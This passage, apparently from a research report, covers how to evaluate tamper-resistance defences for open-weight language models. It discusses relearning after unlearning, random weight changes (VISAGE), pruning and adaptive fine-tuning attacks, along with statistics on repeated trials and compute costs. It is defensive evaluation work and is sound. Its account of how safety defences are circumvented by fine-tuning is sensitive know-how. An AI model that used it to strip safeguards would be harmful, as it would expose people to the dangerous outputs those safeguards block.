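Hossain and colleagues left out sharpness-aware unlearning because they focused on refusals and set aside defences that try to keep a model ignorant of dangerous facts. Their results therefore don't show how well such defences resist relearning. The longer relearning run by Xiao and colleagues comes closer to an independent test, although they were promoting a rival method.

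### Random changes and the safety basin

Tests with random weight changes are more relevant to changes that are not meant to remove safety behaviour, such as rounding weights to save memory, than to fine-tuning attacks. Rounding shifts all the weights slightly without following the gradient of any harmful loss.

Peng and colleagues, who described the safety basin around a model's weights, also proposed a score for it called VISAGE. They move the weights by various distances in random directions, measure the attack success rate at each point, and average how far that rate is below its maximum. A higher score means safety survives more of these changes. The test takes little compute because it requires no fine-tuning.

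VISAGE tests random changes to a model's weights rather than the worst case. If safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, a random change barely moves the model along them, and even a thousand samples would almost certainly include none that moves it far. A defence can therefore improve a model's VISAGE score without making the model any more resistant to fine-tuning.

Attackers can also change weights without fine-tuning, for example by pruning them. RepNoise and TAR are not claimed to resist this, and Qi and colleagues did not test it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that defences against fine-tuning are also weak against simpler interventions.

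### What a convincing test must include

A developer first has to say which attacks the defence should withstand. Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A comparable claim for a model would specify the amount of computation, the kinds of data and the training methods available to the attacker. Testers must then search that whole range. If the claim covers any fine-tuning, they have to include LoRA, unusual learning-rate schedules and unfamiliar data.

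Testers should also repeat the attack enough times and report the worst result as well as the average. Five failed attempts are weak evidence of security, because an attack that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. A tester needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works one time in ten.

Testers should adapt their attacks to the defence. The attack that works best on an undefended model may fail on a defended one for a reason that is easy to correct, such as TAR's unstable early steps. Testers can find such weaknesses by studying how the defence works, as Qi and colleagues did, or by searching for the best attack on each defended model. They should search just as thoroughly for the best attack on the undefended model, so that a difference in search effort isn't mistaken for protection by the defence.

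Measuring harmfulness during the attack also shows how long a defence delays the attacker. If two models are equally harmful after 1,000 steps, but one became harmful after 20 steps and the other after 900, a test run only at the end would rate them the same, even though the second defence delayed the attacker much longer. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, tracks a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning and compares models using a measure called the tamper resistance integral.

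Testers should measure ordinary usefulness before and after the attack, and check whether the defence has weakened other safety behaviour. Each check needs more than one benchmark. In TamperBench, increases in StrongREJECT scores correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases in three other measures of harm. To test claims that a defence has removed knowledge, Qi and colleagues recommend changing the question format and fine-tuning on unrelated data.

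Such testing takes a lot of computation. Forty trials for each of nine kinds of tampering make 360 attacks on a single model, or 7,560 for the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues themselves defended. This may be one reason the outside tests cover only small models. All the defended models in Qi and colleagues' study and in TamperBench have 7 or 8 billion weights. Rosati and colleagues' own tests of RepNoise included a Llama-2 model with 13 billion.

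Hossain and colleagues also attacked two larger models without added defences. Harmful LoRA fine-tuning raised the harm score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight models in the same families. Greater size did not protect these models, but no one has shown whether the defences would work better or worse on them. Testing TAR at that scale would take an especially large amount of compute because it simulates attacks.
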